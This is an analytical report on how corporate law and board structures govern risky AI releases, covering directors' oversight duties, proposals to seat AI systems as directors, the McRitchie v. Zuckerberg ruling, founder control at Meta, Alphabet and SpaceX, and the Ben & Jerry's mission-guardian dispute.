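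The outcome changes if the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, had the tool write the summary and then sent it out as his own work. The directors relied on an officer, and section 141(e) protects them if they did so in good faith. The general counsel may have been grossly negligent in not checking the summary, and a charter clause cannot protect him from a suit on the company's behalf. If he noticed the omission and let it stand because the chief executive wanted to launch, he has probably breached his duty of loyalty too.

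Now suppose the directors had learned from an internal review in March that the tool left out one serious safety finding in five, and they kept using it without checks. They would be at much greater risk, because the review shows they knew their source was faulty. A court could find that they consciously disregarded their duties, and no charter clause would excuse that.

The tool also creates a record of what directors ask it, and Goodwin warns that a company may have to hand over those questions if someone sues. In February 2026 a federal court in New York held that legal privilege did not cover documents that a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool on his own initiative. A director who asked a chatbot before the vote whether the model could attack hospitals would find it hard to claim later that they were unaware of the risk.

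Goodwin recommends deleting such material on a fixed schedule, unless litigation requires the company to keep it, and treating the approved minutes as the only official record. This is sensible for protecting confidential information and frank discussion, but following it would also destroy some of the best evidence of what directors knew, and Delaware has already limited shareholders' access to internal records.

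### Monitoring the system that does the monitoring

Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that the duty to monitor extends to the AI systems that produce the board's information. If AI determines which problems enter a company's reporting system, directors have to supervise that AI too. Matera thinks this changes what directors need to show to prove they were trying, but not the legal standard itself.

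Directors need to know where the company relies on AI to detect problems and which executive is responsible for it, but they need not understand a model's inner workings. That executive should report to the board regularly, and someone should periodically review how well the system performs and what its limits are. Staff need a way to report problems with the system to the board. Section 141(e) may give little protection to directors who handed monitoring over to AI years ago and never reconsidered the decision, even if they relied on a competent vendor.

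The periodic review is important because a drop in alerts may mean either that the company has become safer or that the system has stopped noticing problems. Matera calls signs of a faulty monitor "second-order red flags". They include declining accuracy, alert rates that stay flat for no clear reason, and complaints from regulators or whistleblowers about problems the system never flagged. He writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that directors cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appeared. But if they learn that the system is missing problems and do nothing, a judge may infer bad faith.

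A board could ask for a fairly simple check of the complaints an AI system doesn't pass on. Suppose the system reads 10,000 complaints a month and passes 50 to the safety team. Staff read a random 500 of the other 9,950 and find two serious ones, which suggests that the system missed about 40 in total. Even if all 50 complaints it passed on were serious, it is catching little more than half of the serious ones. An estimate based on two complaints is very rough, but it is a good reason to order a larger sample.

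Matera's argument is a natural extension of the existing cases, but it gives boards an incentive not to order reviews. A board that never orders one never receives evidence that the system is failing, so it has less to consciously disregard. It could still face a claim that it had not made a good-faith effort to supervise its reporting system. The strength of that claim depends partly on the ruling in the Blue Bell trial.

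### The proposal to seat AI as an independent director

The legal scholar Zhaoyi Li has proposed giving AI systems seats and votes as independent directors. An AI director would have no friends in the boardroom and no career to protect. Resnick, in *The Independence Illusion*, predicts that the governance establishment will resist the idea because AI directors would meet the standards of independence "too well", exposing how little those standards require of human directors.

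Resnick, a law student at Stanford, thinks social ties make real independence impossible for human directors. Companies rarely appoint independent directors without management's approval, and the candidates tend to belong to the same circles as the executives they will supervise. His main example is Block, the payments company led by Jack Dorsey, which paid $300 million for a struggling music service owned by Dorsey's friend Jay-Z. A Delaware judge called the deal "by all accounts, a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders' suit because friendship alone does not disqualify a director. In another case, joint ownership of a private plane was enough to cast doubt on a director's independence. Resnick concludes that judges decide who is independent largely by impression.

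He wants lawmakers to consider AI directors if they really value independence, and to stop presenting independence as the goal if they prefer well-connected people who trust one another.

Critics may object that an AI system reflects its designers' biases. Resnick replies that the right comparison is with human directors, whose biases, including those that come from friendship, are harder to examine and correct. He has a point about testing, because a company could give a system 1,000 invented release decisions and count how often it objects when the evidence of danger is strong. The system might behave differently in a real vote, but no company can test a human candidate nearly as thoroughly.

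### The legal bar and the appointments so far

A Delaware corporation cannot appoint an AI director, because the Delaware Code requires every board member to be "a natural person", meaning a human being. A company may still use an AI system as an adviser or observer, since neither role carries a vote.

International Holding Company, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi, created an observer post for a system called Aiden Insight. It follows live discussions and offers data and suggestions, according to Ospanov's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025). In Britain, Lloyds Banking Group uses an AI agent to help plan agendas and analyse material before high-level meetings.

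An algorithm's formal vote on a board can mean little in practice. In 2014, the venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures put an algorithm on its board with full voting power over investments. INSEAD Knowledge describes it as a faster data analyst whose recommendations the human directors weighed.

The best-documented appointment of an AI director is at Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund. In 2025 the government, its only shareholder, made a system called SKAI an independent director with a vote. Birchall reports the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. But Kazakhstan, like Delaware, allows only natural persons to be directors, and the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks the law. SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. Ospanov, a lawyer, advises investors to consider getting written promises of compensation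 in case a court cancels a decision that SKAI took part in.

SKAI is also not very independent. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). The fund also uses the name SKAI for its wider set of in-house AI assistants. Ospanov points out that people have to upload SKAI's documents, configure its participation and sign any absentee ballot for it, which a court might treat as delegation. Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their work.

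Samruk-Kazyna has described SKAI's status inconsistently. It told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but in December 2025 it counted four independent directors on a board of eight, and its *Board of Directors* page lists four human independent directors alongside SKAI. The fund seems to count SKAI as a director but not as an independent one.

### An AI board against six human boards

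Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School led an experiment that compared six boards of human executives with one board of AI chatbots. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, describes the design. Each board had the same agenda and business problem for a two-hour meeting, and the researchers kept transcripts. Human experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight criteria:

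- the quality of their decisions
- how practical those decisions were
- collective learning
- directors' participation
- use of facts
- fairness of the process
- depth of discussion
- the chair's performance

The AI board did better on almost all of them. Assessors found that the human directors kept going over their options and made little use of the papers. The AI board cited figures, resolved discrepancies between documents and set out next steps, but it was weaker on the personal side of governance, such as building trust. Stern gives no scores, so the size of the AI board's lead is unclear.

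The result is believable, because language models are good at reading long documents closely and busy executives often are not. But the study included only one AI board, and AI assessors may favour the kind of argument that AI systems produce. The eight criteria also measure how well a board handles the information it is given, not whether it would give up profit to protect outsiders or notice that executives had left something out.

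An older experiment, reported by Entrepreneur, found that AI coped badly with sudden shocks such as a pandemic, a weakness that matters more for safety. In 2024, Cambridge Judge Business School researchers compared AI with 344 people in a simulation of running a company. The AI did better in most situations, but a virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed humans. Models have improved so much since then that this weakness may no longer exist. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), a newer test of language models as chief executives, leaves the comparison with humans to future work.

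### Who writes the instructions

An AI director with no ties to the executives would have one less reason to approve a dangerous release, but its independence would not give it a reason to oppose one. Suppose a company instructs its AI director to maximise value for shareholders. A release will earn $2 billion and do $5 billion of harm to outsiders, of which the company will have to pay only $100 million. The other $4.9 billion is an external cost, harm the company causes but does not pay for. A system that follows its instructions perfectly will vote for the release, though it would vote against if the company told it to count all the harm.

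*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes simulated boards whose directors were language models. The boards voted on a pool of 154 proposals, and the researchers used prompts to set how much each board's directors trusted AI.

An AI director's independence depends most on who writes its instructions and who can change them. A vendor trains the model, but a company's managers would usually choose the product, configure it and decide which documents it receives. If they could also edit its instructions, it would be less independent than a human director, whom managers cannot remove on their own. Resnick's argument about patching weakens his own case here, because managers who can correct a system's errors can also stop it from raising objections.

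Shareholders could write the instructions instead, but many of them would have the same financial reason to ignore external costs. A regulator or a body with a public mission could write them and forbid executives to change them. The public's protection would then come from that body's authority, which it could also use to appoint a human director. A human can also resign in protest, take concerns to a regulator, or lose money and reputation over a bad decision.

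AI looks more useful to a board for critiquing decisions than for voting on them. Nanyang Technological University (2026) discusses an AI "shadow board" that works through the same decisions as the real one, so that directors arrive better prepared. A safety committee could have such a system read every test result and list the reasons not to release a model, using instructions that the committee writes and executives cannot change. The directors could answer each objection in writing before they vote, which would also leave a record of what they knew.

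## Whose interests count: the Meta shareholder case and founder-controlled companies

Whoever writes an AI director's instructions decides whether it considers harm to people outside the company. Delaware law has largely settled that question for the human directors of ordinary corporations, who work for the company and its shareholders. But most shareholders of a large company also own shares in hundreds of others, and a disaster at one company can damage the rest. In 2022 a Meta shareholder sued, arguing that directors must take that damage into account.

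### The claim against Meta

The shareholder, James McRitchie, is well known for putting proposals to a vote at companies' annual meetings. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to look after the whole market and not just individual companies, supported his suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

McRitchie based his argument on how people invest. *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) states that institutional investors owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, and that the law requires many of them to diversify. The return on a diversified portfolio depends mostly on how the whole market performs. If Meta earns an extra $1 billion by doing $3 billion of damage to other companies, an investor who owns shares in all of them loses money overall. McRitchie concluded that directors who owe duties to "stockholders"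 owe them to people with diversified portfolios, and so must consider the company's effects on the rest of the economy.

He accused Meta of causing this kind of damage, relying on press reports about internal documents leaked by a whistleblower. Meta's researchers had found that heavier Instagram use made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. A change to Facebook's algorithm had increased engagement, but internal memos described the result as "an angrier place". The board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, while Meta spent $44 billion in 2021 buying back its own shares. The case ended before anyone had to prove or disprove these claims.

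McRitchie also argued that the directors' own shares gave them a conflict of interest. Meta requires its outside directors to hold at least $750,000 of its stock, so they profit when Meta gains at the rest of the market's expense. If the court had agreed, the directors would have had to prove that their decisions were fair or swap their Meta shares for diversified portfolios.

### Why the court rejected it

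Travis Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, dismissed the suit in April 2024. He held that directors owe their duty to shareholders as owners of that company, and that the duty does not extend to shareholders' other investments or personal interests.

No earlier Delaware decision had stated this rule explicitly, so Laster inferred it from how courts had decided other disputes. Some of his best evidence came from takeovers. When one listed company buys another at a high price, an investor with equal stakes in both gains on one what they lose on the other, so they should care only whether the combined business will be worth more. Yet Delaware judges had always asked whether the price was good for the shareholders of the company being sold.

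He also relied on *Revlon*, a 1980s takeover case. Revlon had recently given shareholders notes, a form of debt, in exchange for some of their shares, so many noteholders probably still owned shares. Its directors then favoured one buyer partly because it promised to support the value of the notes. The Delaware Supreme Court nonetheless found that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty, because they should have been getting the best price for the shares. In a later case, a company bought back retired executives' shares for about $162 each shortly before a sale that brought in about $700 a share. The executives lost because the company was using a contractual right, and the directors had no duty to protect them as parties to that contract.

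These decisions bound Laster, but he also doubted that McRitchie's rule would be an improvement. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock had pointed out that the interests of an investor who owns shares across the whole market can differ from the public's. Such an investor would want competing companies to produce less and charge more. By the same reasoning, an investor with a stake in every frontier AI developer would want them to race less, which might make their models safer, but would also want them to raise their prices.

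Laster called harm to outsiders a serious concern and thought regulation was the way to deal with it, as Strine had argued in two articles. If Delaware made directors answer for damage to the whole economy, companies that objected could move to another state.

Laster also noted that any company can adopt McRitchie's rule voluntarily. A charter could forbid the company from profiting at the economy's expense, or state that its directors serve shareholders as diversified investors. But Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta and could block such a change.

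If McRitchie had been right about the law, the usual charter clause might not have protected Meta's directors from damages, because Laster thought that directors who deliberately pursued the wrong goal might have acted in bad faith. The ruling appears to stand, since the legal research service Midpage listed no later history for it as of May 2026.

Laster's reading of the earlier cases is convincing, but his policy argument is weaker where the danger is a large accident. When most of the damage would fall outside the company, an investor who owns the whole market is a better stand-in for the public than one who owns only that company, though still an imperfect one.

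### A release worth $10 billion

A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can be. An AI developer worth $500 billion could release a model that would add $10 billion to its value. The directors have good evidence that the model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out the developer, cost other listed companies $2 trillion and cost everyone else $3 trillion.

| Whose money counts | Gain | Expected loss | Expected result |
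|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's shareholders | $10bn | 1% of $500bn = $5bn | +$5bn |
| Investors who own the whole market | $10bn | 1% of $2.5tn = $25bn | −$15bn |
| Society as a whole | $10bn | 1% of $5.5tn = $55bn | −$45bn |

Each row includes the losses in the row above it. (The table counts the $10 billion gain even if the disaster happens, which changes the results by only $0.1 billion.)

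A director of an ordinary corporation can approve this release without breaching any duty, even if she has read every test result, has no tie to the chief executive and correctly believes that the risk is 1%. On these numbers, the release benefits the developer's shareholders at any risk below 2%. Investors who own the whole market would want to stop it if the risk were above 0.4%, and society would want to stop it above about 0.18%. Making the director more independent of the executives would not change her limit, because it depends on whose interests she is supposed to serve.

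McRitchie's rule would stop this release, but only because so much of the damage falls on listed companies. If the disaster cost other listed companies $200 billion instead of $2 trillion, investors who own the whole market would gain $3 billion, while society would still lose $27 billion. Harm to people who own no shares and work for no listed company has little effect on the value of a portfolio.

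Making the developer pay for the harm it causes is a good remedy for medium-sized accidents. Suppose a release adds the same $10 billion but has a 10% chance of doing $150 billion of harm to outsiders. Shareholders want the release if the developer pays nothing for that harm, but if it must pay in full, they face an expected bill of $15 billion and want the board to stop the release.

Damages do much less to deter a release that could cause the $5 trillion disaster, because the disaster would already wipe out the company's value and shareholders cannot lose more than they put in. Whether a court ordered the developer to pay $1 trillion or $5 trillion, the release would still be worth $5 billion to its shareholders before the outcome was known. The victims would divide whatever was left, perhaps some data centres. Strine's proposal to make AI companies pay even when nobody can prove carelessness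 has the same limit.

A cost or prohibition can change the board's decision only if it applies to the company before the disaster. A government could tax risky releases, refuse permission for them or require developers to buy insurance. No insurer could cover $5 trillion, but even partial cover would give somebody outside the company a financial reason to inspect the model.

### How much room directors have to refuse

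Directors have more freedom to be cautious than the example suggests. McRitchie claimed that the existing rule left directors unable to consider what their decisions cost shareholders in their other investments, which Laster called a caricature. Directors can and should consider harm to society when it affects the company's long-term value. Laster wrote that a company that harms the economy badly enough to become a "pariah" will not create lasting value for its own shareholders.

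Nobody can measure the risk of an AI disaster to within a percentage point. If the board thinks the risk might be 3%, the expected result for its own shareholders falls to −$5 billion, so refusing the release makes financial sense for them. The business judgment rule would protect an honest estimate like this.

The law does not encourage them to make that choice, though. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, Meta argued that directors may consider wider interests but do not have to. Directors who agree that a release is good for shareholders but still want to refuse it need a reason connected with the company's own value. A board that recorded in its minutes that it was giving up shareholders' money purely for the public's sake would be inviting a lawsuit, and most company lawyers would suggest different wording.

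Large funds could make refusal easier. The law professor Jeffrey Gordon argues that diversified funds should vote with their whole portfolio in mind, and that the business judgment rule would protect directors who followed their lead. John Coffee, another law professor, makes a similar case and adds that charter clauses would protect independent directors who could give credible reasons. The five largest institutions owned 28% of Meta's public shares in 2023, so in an ordinary company a handful of fund managers could put pressure on a board. It is less clear that they would, because a fund that paid for its own experts on AI safety would bear the whole cost while its competitors' clients shared the benefit.

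The strictest limit on directors is that they may not knowingly break the law, even when the violation would earn the company more than the penalty. Some economists have argued that a company should break a regulation in that case, but Laster wrote that this idea might pass in an economics course but "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law". If a statute required a safety test that would delay the $10 billion release, the directors would have to run the test even if the fine for skipping it were only $1 billion. A clear statute can therefore change a loyal director's decision even when the penalty is small, while enormous damages may not.

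### Founders who can outvote everyone else

All of this assumes the board has some power of its own, but at several of the companies developing the most capable AI models, one or two founders can choose the directors.

Meta sells Class A shares, with one vote each, to the public, while insiders hold Class B shares, with ten votes each. Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the company at the time of McRitchie's suit and had a majority of the votes. If all his shares were Class B and nobody else held Class B shares, that stake would carry about 61% of the votes. He is also the chief executive, so directors who wanted to dismiss him would have to oppose the person who decides whether they keep their seats. Neither the settlement of the Cambridge Analytica lawsuit nor the company's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts, changed who controls the company.

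Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, together hold just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, also through ten-vote shares. Alphabet has another class of shares with no votes. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019 but stayed on the board. They could check the chief executive, since together they can replace him and they do not depend on him for their seats, but other shareholders cannot make them do so.

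Elon Musk has more control over SpaceX than any of these founders has over Meta or Alphabet. SpaceX became a frontier developer in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models, and it sold shares to the public that June. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority of the board. Musk controls that vote, and he controls the election of the remaining directors as long as he has most of the votes overall. He was expected to hold about 82% of the votes after the sale, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*. SpaceX is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and said it would use the exemptions from some independence requirements.

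The most unusual provision allows only the Class B shareholders to remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board (Fortune, 2026). He controls their votes, so, as investors wrote in a letter, he can lose his position only by voting against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, called the provision "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, according to Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. That power is the main reason to expect a board to restrain a chief executive. SpaceX's directors could still object to the release of a dangerous model, but Musk elected them and they cannot fire him.

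SpaceX is also a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rulings on the duty to monitor do not bind the courts that would hear a case about its directors. Texas law lets a listed company bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set percentage of its shares, up to 3%. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), whose members include large pension funds, told SpaceX in a letter that buyers of its Class A shares would have "little or no voice". The council also pointed to a bylaw on arbitration, which is usually private. A dispute like the one over Blue Bell's ice cream might therefore end without any public account of what the directors knew.

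Some investors see this freedom as an advantage because they trust Musk to make the company as valuable as possible. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026) argues that they should worry too. Critics of founder control usually object that the founder might take value from other shareholders. An AI disaster raises a different problem, because a founder who treated other shareholders fairly could still approve the release in the example.

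Founder control still has a reasonable case, because a founder might lose nearly everything if one developer collapses, while a fund that owns the whole market would lose only a small part of its wealth. According to the letter that Fortune describes, Musk held 42% of SpaceX's equity. A founder with that stake in the $500 billion developer would risk $210 billion for a gain of $4.2 billion, and might well refuse a bet that a fund interested only in that company's returns would take. A founder who wants to delay a model can also ignore impatient investors. But founder control protects the public only if the founder takes the danger seriously, and nobody can overrule a founder who doesn't.

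xAI shows how easily a founder-controlled company can drop a commitment to the public. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was then suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own mission. Shareholders with enough votes can remove a public benefit from a charter, so a founder who holds those votes can end the commitment alone. Anthropic has tried to avoid this by letting a trust, instead of its founders, elect most of its board.

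### Shareholder proposals and proxy advisers

Shareholders who cannot replace the directors can still put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Most such votes are advisory, so a board may ignore even a majority, although directors who do so can lose support at the next election.

In 2022, Meta's shareholders voted on four proposals about the kinds of harm McRitchie had in mind. One was for a report on whether Meta's pursuit of its own profits threatened the returns of diversified shareholders. The others concerned the metaverse (Meta's virtual-reality project), mental health and advertising. The board opposed all four, and none could pass without Zuckerberg's votes.

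Shareholder proposals on AI have done fairly well at companies without a controlling founder. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, proposed that Apple report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines for it, and won 37.5% of the vote in February 2024. A similar proposal at Netflix won about 43% that June. Both failed, but results of this size usually get a board's attention.

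The same level of support looks much weaker at a founder-controlled company. If Zuckerberg held 61% of the votes at Meta and opposed a proposal that 37.5% of the other votes supported, the announced result would be about 15%. At SpaceX, with Musk opposed, it would be under 7%. Even if every other shareholder voted in favour, the result would be only 39% at Meta and 18% at SpaceX.

Measuring outside shareholders' support for a proposal requires excluding the founder's votes. At Meta, a proposal that wins 20% of the vote with Zuckerberg against it has the support of just over half of the votes he does not control. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that everyone votes and that no other insiders vote with him, but it is a better guide to outside opinion than the announced total, which a board can easily present as a clear rejection.

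Many funds own shares in thousands of companies and buy voting advice from two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Both generally recommend votes against some directors at companies whose shares carry unequal votes, unless the arrangement expires within about seven years. These recommendations have not ended founder control at Meta or Alphabet, because the founders can re-elect the directors themselves.

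ISS judges proposals about social issues, including AI, mainly by whether they would protect or increase shareholder value. Glass Lewis introduced a policy on AI oversight in 2025. It generally does not oppose directors over AI unless there has been a serious incident, and it may recommend votes against them if poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. In the example, shareholders would meet that condition only after the disaster, when their shares were worthless. If a developer's model did great damage to outsiders but none to its own share price, the condition might never be met. Glass Lewis has said it will stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations in 2027 and tailor its advice to each client's views. Funds that want to count harm to the rest of their portfolios could then ask for advice on that basis.

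## Ben & Jerry's: directors with a social mission and no one to answer to

Shareholders can rarely make a company take into account the harm it does to outsiders, especially when a founder outvotes them. Another approach is to appoint mission guardians, who can put a company's social purpose ahead of its investors' wishes. Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, has had them since 2000. Its independent directors fought its owner in public for more than four years and then lost their seats. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, treat the case as a warning about OpenAI and Anthropic.

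### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and made progressive politics part of the business. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 for $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. To get the deal, Unilever accepted a board it would not control.

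The board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine, and they elected their own successors and the chair by majority vote. An independent director could be removed only if a majority of the nine requested it, so Unilever could not vote one out even though it owned every share.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and its brand. It could stop the chief executive from using or licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of directors reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. It also decided how to divide the company's charitable giving, part of which went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. Unilever controlled everything else, including finance and operations. It chose the chief executive after consulting one or two directors, and the chief executive ran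 the staff, so the board could not give employees orders.

The founding documents listed 11 social priorities, such as sustainability, charity and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows. The mission could evolve if it stayed consistent with its history, and the company's articles described the mission as "progressive" and "nonpartisan". Vermont law required the directors to act carefully, in good faith and in what they reasonably believed to be the company's best interests, a phrase vague enough to cover a good deal of activism.

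For two decades, Unilever and the directors kept their arguments private. The company sold flavours celebrating Barack Obama's presidency and calling for action on climate change. By the directors' account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected that closing it would devastate the local economy. They sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not until 2022.

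### From the 2021 announcement to the separation

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, including the West Bank, and from about 2014 activists pressed the board to end those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who ran the nonprofit Oakland Institute, became chair in 2018. In 2020 the board asked managers for a plan to end sales in Israeli settlements, and the company amended Zinger's licence to cover only the State of Israel. He kept selling in the territories. According to Fried and Reiter, he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location.

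On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that selling ice cream in the occupied territories was inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it ran out at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not wanted that promise and told NBC News that the statement did not reflect their position.

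At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued Ben & Jerry's and Unilever for breach of contract. Unilever's shareholders also sued, but a court later dismissed their case. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement two months later.

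By then Unilever had settled with Zinger. In June 2022 it gave him everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English trademarks. Zinger, who had been a licensee with six months left on his contract, became an owner who could sell there indefinitely.

The directors sued in July, claiming that the transfer broke the 2000 agreement. They settled with Unilever that December, so no court decided whether it had the right to make the transfer. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to the company's reasonable consent. In 2023 it added $2 million a year, for at least ten years, to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or support them in other ways. It then rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.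 In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding payments, blocking posts about Gaza and threatening to dismantle the board. Unilever denied all of this.

Unilever had already decided to separate its whole ice cream division. The new owner of Ben & Jerry's, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, began trading on the stock market in December 2025. Unilever kept 19.9% of it, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

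### How the independent directors lost their seats

Magnum removed the independent directors within weeks. It added a nine-year term limit to Ben & Jerry's bylaws that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two company appointees. The directors challenged both changes in court, and the foundation joined their suit after the company stopped funding it. Magnum told Marrow that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement".

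In August 2026 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the suit's ten claims and part of an eighth, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports. He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on the board. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims over missed payments can proceed.

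Five days later Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors with backgrounds in civil rights and social justice, whom it had chosen with the help of a search firm. Cohen said the company had added them improperly, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). A spokeswoman replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. She also said that Magnum had nothing to do with them, according to the Dutch report *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk* (Nieuws.nl). Under the rules of 2000, independent directors elect their own successors, but by August no independent directors remained to vote.

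Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, saying they discredited her because she supports Palestinian rights. Magnum says she was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California said in late October he was unlikely to dismiss her claims.

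### Why guardians might do too little or too much

The usual criticism of mission guardians is that they will do too little. A company can pay directors in shares to reward them for raising profits, but it has no similar way to reward them for something as open-ended as benefiting society. Founders, investors, business partners and employees who own shares all press for profit, and a guardian gains nothing by resisting them. Market pressure then moves the company from its social aims towards profit, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift.

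Fried and Reiter accept this criticism but add that the same guardians may do too much. Investors cannot replace them, and the guardians' rewards do not depend on whether the mission succeeds, so they lose little when a bold decision goes wrong. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals" and say they can cause "double trouble" by hurting investors and also bringing about the opposite of what they wanted.

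The argument depends mostly on the claim that guardians defeat their own mission. Fried and Reiter accept that if guardians cost investors money but advance the mission, the arrangement has arguably worked as intended. A guardian who refused the $10 billion AI release in the earlier example would leave the developer's shareholders worse off and society much better off.

Fried and Reiter see double trouble again in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. They think Anthropic is safer for investors because a large enough majority of its shareholders can end the trust that appoints directors. They concede that this shareholder power also makes Anthropic's guardians more likely to do too little.

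### Did the directors cause Unilever's losses?

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Both figures reflect everything that affected Unilever's share price in those periods. The company released disappointing results in the same week as the announcement, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and the headline of the news story they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. The longer period runs into January 2022, when investors learned of Unilever's unsuccessful bid for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK. The Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite for Jope's departure mentions that bid and Peltz's arrival but does not mention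 ice cream.

A loss of $10 billion is also about 30 times what Unilever paid for Ben & Jerry's. The dispute could have cost that much only if investors expected boycotts to spread to Unilever's other brands, or concluded that its managers had lost control. Either is possible, but Fried and Reiter do not separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of the poor results. A fairer test would compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies in the few days between the announcement and the results.

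The state divestments came to almost $1 billion, according to Gioino. That is under 1% of a company then worth about $150 billion, and when a pension fund sells its shares, another investor buys them. The costs that clearly trace back to the directors are the lawsuits, the managers' time and settlement promises worth about $25 million over ten years. Those costs are about one four-hundredth of $10 billion.

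Fried and Reiter suggest that Unilever may have separated its ice cream business partly to escape the directors. That is possible, but the separation covered all of Unilever's ice cream brands, not just Ben & Jerry's.

Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of these disputes. This is a reason to check the figures, though it does not make the argument wrong.

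### Did they defeat their own mission?

On sales in Israel, Fried and Reiter have a good case. Before 2022 the board had some power over whether Zinger's licence continued. The directors risked that power and lost it, and now nobody at Ben & Jerry's has any. But "the opposite of what they sought" is too strong, because Unilever wanted to stay in Israel and the sales would probably have continued if the directors had said nothing. Fried and Reiter also allow, in a footnote, that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. If the directors wanted to distance the company from the sales, they partly succeeded, since Zinger now sells under his own rights and without the English trademarks.

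In the directors' account, Unilever broke a contract. It had agreed in writing that they could protect the brand, then moved the Israeli business out of their control. They say it also suppressed planned criticism of Donald Trump and removed a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denies censoring anyone and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily. If the directors are right, the mission failed because they had too little power. Unilever's appointee controlled the staff and the website, and Unilever controlled the money.

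Fried and Reiter answer that the directors exceeded their mandate, because boycotting Israel was partisan and had never been part of the company's historical mission. The history supports them. Ben & Jerry's had sold ice cream in Israel since the 1980s, and in 2000 it promised to help Unilever win the right to do business there. But they are wrong that the mission covered only matters such as farming and charity. The company's articles also commit it to "eliminate injustices" in "local, national and international communities", and Unilever had tolerated a flavour for Obama. Both sides can plausibly read the mandate in their own favour, which makes it a poor basis for letting directors overrule the owner.

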